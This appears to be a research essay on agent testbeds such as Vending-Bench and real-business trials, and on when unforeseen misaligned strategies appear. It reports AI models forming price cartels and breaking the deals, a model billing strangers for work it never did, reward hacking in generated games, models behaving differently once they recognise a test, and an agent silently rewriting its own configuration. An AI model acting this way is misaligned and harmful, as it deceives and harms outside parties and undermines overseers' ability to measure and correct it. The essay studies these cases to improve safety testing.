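Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, then undercut it. Сизов's Ukrainian article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026) gives the details. All three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then matched the new price. Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking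 the agreement, although Sol had broken it first. The management never intervened.

Once researchers know about a behaviour like this, they can measure how often it occurs. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Price-fixing is therefore now on $L$, and the long simulation also tests for a known failure.

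Newer benchmarks simulate other kinds of business. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a supermarket, a cross-border shop and up to four online stores that share a warehouse. It notes that such benchmarks mainly evaluate the accumulated economic outcome. Most therefore have the same weakness as the balance in *Vending-Bench*, unless someone also reads what the agents wrote.

### Real customers

Some researchers have replaced the simulated customers with real ones. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices through the payment company Stripe, billing them $12,431 for work it had not done.

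This resembles what can happen after a patch. Blocking one channel made another more attractive, and the second was used both to advertise and to ask people for money they did not owe. An earlier run had produced destructive behaviour, so the researchers had reason to expect some kind of trouble, but few people would have predicted these false requests for payment.

However, strangers had not agreed to take part. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts, but it could not undo the 2,797 spam emails.

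Andon Labs set stricter rules for its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent and run real businesses. The rules required easy refunds and forbade cold outreach, which excludes both of Qwen's strategies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

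Here the proxy rewarded doing very little. One business that sold funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, while one with no sales lost only $18. An agent that spent nothing would presumably have beaten all 15. Declining to waste money can be good judgement rather than misalignment, but the designers wanted a flourishing business.

### Software that builds the worlds

POET, an algorithm from 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that cross them. It keeps changing the courses, discards those that are too easy or too hard, and tries walkers from one course on another. Its successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), introduced a count of the new environments the system creates and solves. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) explains that a course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard when it appears and some agent eventually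 solves it.

On this measure, the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. It could combine only a few types of regularly shaped obstacle, and it ran out of new courses. The enhanced version could generate more varied ground, and its score was still rising when the runs ended. This fits the view that a system stops producing novelty when its space of designs is too small, although the enhanced version might also have levelled off in longer runs.

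The count does not measure how an agent solved a course. A walker that got past an obstacle by exploiting a bug in the physics would add one to the total, just like a walker that climbed over it. A safety testbed would also need a check on the solutions themselves.

#### Games that are hard to search

POET varies the terrain but not the rules of its world. In *Autoverse*, Earle and Togelius (2024) let evolution change the rules too. Their games take place on a grid, and each rule replaces one small pattern of tiles with another. For example, a rule might turn a wall into food whenever the player pushes against it. They suspect that open-ended learning has stalled partly because its environments have not been rich enough.

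To find complex games, Earle and Togelius rewarded those in which a search program needed many steps to discover its best solution. Most of the resulting games were unstable, with most of the map changing at every step. They suggest this happened because the search program saves time by ignoring states it has already seen, and it rarely sees the same state twice in an unstable world.

In a still maze with 100 open cells, a player who can face four ways has only 400 possible states. In a chaotic enough world, each sequence of actions could lead to a different state, and with three actions per step, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of ten actions. Searching these states takes far longer, even though the game may contain nothing worth learning.

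The process that generated the games had in effect found a reward hack. Search length was a proxy for interesting complexity, and chaos was an easy way to increase it. A generated testbed can therefore surprise its designers before any agent has trained in it.

The games differed in ways that affected agents' scores. In games they had not trained on, agents that could see each game's rules averaged 166, compared with 152 for agents that could not, though the spread of results was about 16 points in each group.

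#### A curious search through Flow-Lenia

In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) searched for variety instead of difficulty. They described each Flow-Lenia world by seven measurements, including how well a video of it compresses and how evenly its matter is spread at several scales. Their program picks random target values for these measurements, finds the known world closest to them, changes that world's settings slightly and runs the result.

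Dividing each of the seven measurements into five ranges gives $5^7 = 78{,}125$ combinations. The search found worlds in 576 of them, while random settings reached only 205. This comparison favours the search, which was designed to vary exactly these measurements. Even the search filled less than 1 percent of the combinations, although many of them are probably impossible.

The more surprising results came when Michel and colleagues chose 40 varied worlds and ran each at six sizes and for seven lengths of time, making 1,680 simulations in all. On the largest grid, which had 36 times the original area, some worlds formed coherent structures that could not have been seen in the small version because they were bigger than the whole original grid. These structures may be temporary, because the largest worlds had often not settled by the end.

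This two-stage method is useful for testbeds because most of the search takes place in small worlds that need little compute. However, it can miss worlds that look dull when small but become interesting at a larger scale. Choosing varied worlds instead of only the highest-scoring ones reduces that risk but does not remove it.

#### Searching for an agent's weaknesses

The same kind of search can look for situations in which a finished agent fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas by the position of the ball. It repeatedly changes the starting situation and stores the situations in which TiZero does worst compared with another policy. Some of the weaknesses it exposed involved the offside rule.

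Automated auditing tools extend the idea to language models. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to play the user and simulate the tools while another model responds. A third model scores the conversation. In its first study, Petri ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers had written the scenarios, but they still learned from them that the models seemed to react more to narrative cues than to actual harm.

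An auditing model can improvise an environment as it goes, so researchers don't need to build a complete one in advance, but it can only simulate what it thinks of. A real package service has faults that its makers overlooked, while a simulated one has faults only if the auditor invents them or makes a mistake.

### Repeating and explaining a surprise

A richer testbed gives less repeatable results. On the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has an average balance of $11,182, plus or minus $2,094 (19 percent). A strategy that appears in one run might not appear in the next five.

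In *Position*, the conference version of their argument about open-ended agents, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) explain why such systems are hard to investigate. A small early difference can lead to a completely different history, and researchers may be unable to recreate the intermediate states that led to a result. Rerunning the system with one condition changed does not isolate that condition's effect, because everything afterwards changes too.

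Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a system for a fixed time, saving its state, and continuing from there in many independent copies. If the copies soon differ, the outcome depends on later accidents. If they all reach the same outcome, something in their shared history had already determined it.

Restarting copies of an agent from saved points in a simulation could show when a strategy became likely. Suppose an agent forms a cartel on day 160 of a simulated year. If 1 of 20 copies restarted from day 100 also forms one, but 18 of 20 restarted from day 150 do, investigators know to examine what happened between those days. The method requires saving the entire world, including the agent's notes and any unanswered emails, which is possible in a simulation but not in a business with real customers.

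### Agents that recognise the test

A surprising strategy may also be a reaction to being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 behaved in *Vending-Bench 2*. The model identified the scenario as a test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a level of base sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th.

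Some of the model's suspicions were correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund requests. But its suspicions make the result hard to interpret, because a model that is only being cautious can place the same small orders as one that thinks every event is a trap.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share $u_r$ of runs when it believes the situation is real and in a share $u_t$ when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share $s$ of runs, researchers will measure

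$$(1 - s)\,u_r + s\,u_t.$$

With $u_r = 10\%$, $u_t = 1\%$ and $s = 80\%$, the measured rate is 2.8 percent, less than a third of the rate in real use. The measured rate could also be too high, since a model might lie more freely to suppliers it thinks are imaginary.

Generated worlds help with one cause of this problem, because a model cannot have read about a world that did not exist when it was trained. The model might still notice that the world looks artificial. Tests in real businesses are more convincing, but the model's mistakes there affect real people.

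### Creativity against control

Testbeds need freedom to produce surprises and restrictions to keep them harmless. Ecoffet and colleagues regard this as a basic tension in open-ended search, their term for any method that keeps looking for new things without a fixed target. They compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they may study and whom they may tell. The free society will probably discover more, including things better left undiscovered, while the controlled one may never develop the technology.

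Their argument rests on how indirectly a designer influences such a system. There is already a gap between what the designer rewards and what the designer hopes for, and agents that can learn also develop incentives of their own, which can move the outcome even further from what the designer wanted. Evolution, for example, favoured hunger because it kept our ancestors alive, and the same hunger now contributes to obesity.

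Ecoffet and colleagues say that the evidence on whether people can control open-ended processes is inconclusive, and they offer few firm recommendations. Breeders have made foxes tame in 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape what such a process has produced. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great damage and failed to control it. Among other problems, the researchers suggest studying how to find many new behaviours without ever trying a catastrophic one, for instance by collecting as many different robot policies as possible while never testing one that hits a wall.

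In their newer paper, Sheth and colleagues add that control also weakens over time. Restrictions that worked at the start may fail once the agent has acquired new skills or changed its surroundings. They also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

The word "necessarily" is too strong. The main example is OpenClaw, an agent platform whose library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Growth outpaced safety work in that project, but one case doesn't show that every project must face the same choice. A better monitor could make a testbed safer without slowing it down or removing any behaviours. The trade-off is more convincing for restrictions that shrink $B$, the set of possible behaviours.

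Testbeds also differ from the systems Ecoffet and colleagues had in mind, because testbed designers want unsafe behaviour to occur. The designers need to contain the effects of that behaviour, which may leave the system being tested more room for creativity than restricting the behaviour itself would.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI has recently chosen tighter control over its models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

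This policy removes the route by which agents reached outside companies in July. It also means that training can no longer reveal any unforeseen strategy that depends on live websites or strangers, such as Qwen's invoices. The models could still use such strategies if they have internet access after release, but researchers would learn what the models do there only from later tests or from deployment.

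Researchers can restore some of the lost richness with substitutes, such as a stored copy of many websites or simulated people who answer emails. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a similar approach for robots, in which training takes place in a rough simulation and a more accurate one stands in for the real world. Comparing the two would show which behaviours depend on errors in the rough simulation. But every substitute leaves things out and may add new loopholes, as the imitation of Doom did.

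A sensible testbed would be isolated from the outside but rich inside, with many services, shared storage and agents that can contact one another. Researchers would then test containment in a separate experiment. In July, both kinds of test happened at once, in a network that people were using for other work.

### Someone has to read the behaviour

An unforeseen strategy often improves the score, as the StarCraft agents' escape across the border did. Researchers can see from the score that something has changed, but they have to look at the behaviour to find out what.

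A long simulation produces a great deal of text to check. In one simulated year of *Vending-Bench 2*, a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens, or pieces of words. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 3,000 to 5,000 hours to read everything from a single run.

Software must therefore do most of the reading, and what it can find depends on what it is asked to look for. A program that checks quoted prices against earlier emails will catch invented quotes but not a cartel. Researchers could instead give a language model the list $L$ and ask it to point out any profitable behaviour that is not on it. They would have to check its suggestions, because METR's investigators found that AI readers make mistakes.

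Summary statistics can suggest where to look. If the price an agent pays falls suddenly, or a rival's sales drop to zero overnight, researchers would have good reason to read that day's emails. But statistics can become less useful as a testbed grows. In the largest Flow-Lenia worlds, two of the coarser measures of how matter is spread were nearly the same for every world, although the videos looked very different. Michel and colleagues built a viewer so that people could compare the measurements with the videos and choose what to study next.

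Reading a random sample of runs can also reveal strategies that leave no unusual statistics. If a strategy appears in 2 percent of runs, a sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance ($1 - 0.98^{50}$) of including it.

Investigators also need to examine what an agent does outside its task. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Someone who read only the agent's answers to its user would have had little chance of finding the cause.

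### A proposed experiment

None of these testbeds was designed to measure how rich an environment must be before unforeseen misaligned strategies appear. The experiment proposed below draws on the evidence so far, and its numbers are illustrative. It builds on Ecoffet and colleagues' suggestion to vary the conditions of an open-ended search widely and see which ones change the outcome.

The starting point is a deliberately plain shop. One agent buys goods from a fixed price list and sells them for a simulated year, and its score is its final balance. Each richer version changes one property:

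| Property | Plain shop | Richer shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted features | A small program written for the test | A complete commercial shop system |
| Size | 10 products | 1,000 products |
| Free text | Orders from a menu | Emails to suppliers that a language model answers |
| Other agents | None | Three rivals that can email one another |
| Lasting changes | Everything resets after each run | Notes and files remain for later agents |

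Before any run, several people and a language model independently list the strategies they expect in all six shops. Each entry must name the feature the strategy uses, because a vague entry such as "the agent cheats" would cover everything. The researchers then seal the list and use the same one throughout. If they added each discovery to it, later conditions would seem less surprising simply because they came later.

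Honest work should be equally profitable in every version of the environment, because models use more exploits when the intended task gets harder. The researchers should run a simple scripted shopkeeper in each version and adjust prices until it earns about the same in all of them.

Readers who do not know the purpose of each condition look for profitable strategies that are not on the list. The researchers count two strategies as one if removing the same feature stops both from working. A separate group decides whether each strategy goes against what the shop's owner would want, since a clever but honest way to save on deliveries would be a discovery like AlphaGo's Move 37 rather than misalignment.

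Researchers can plant exploits to check how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted cases, they are probably missing at least a fifth of the unplanted ones, and likely more, because unfamiliar strategies are harder to spot.

Let $p$ be the chance that a single run produces an unlisted, misaligned strategy. The chance that $n$ runs produce at least one is then $1 - (1 - p)^n$. One reasonable definition of the threshold is the lowest level of a property at which this chance reaches one half. That requires $p$ to be about 0.7 percent with 100 runs, but only about 0.007 percent with 10,000. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a given number of runs, and an environment that seems too poor to produce such strategies in a small laboratory's tests may still produce them when a company starts thousands of agents.

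To find a threshold, the researchers would need to test several levels of each property, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 products. It would be cheaper to compare the two extremes first and test the levels in between only for properties that make a difference. Distinguishing a rate of 2 percent from one of 8 percent takes about 200 runs per condition by the usual statistical standards, so the plain shop and its five variants need 1,200 runs. At the prices Andon Labs gives for a year of *Vending-Bench 2*, that would cost about $125,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $972,000 with GPT-6 Astra. A shorter simulated period would cost less but could miss strategies that take months to develop.

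Repeating the experiment with a stronger agent would test whether the richness threshold depends on ability. The two agents should differ clearly in ability but as little as possible in training. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 differ enough in ability, having ended *Vending-Bench 2* with average balances of $35 and $10,537, although their training surely differed too. The threshold should fall if greater ability mainly helps an agent find exploits, but it could rise if the stronger agent recognises exploits and leaves them alone.

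Researchers could separate these effects with an extra set of runs in which they tell both agents that any method is acceptable. If a strategy appears only with this permission, the agent can find it but normally declines to use it. The researchers should also ask readers to note every run in which the agent mentions being in a test, and compare those runs with the rest.

Changing one property at a time cannot show whether two properties matter only in combination, as world size and the number of neurons did in Geb. Testing all ten pairs would take another 2,000 runs per agent. Free text and other agents are a good first pair to test, because a price agreement needs both a rival and a way to propose the agreement.
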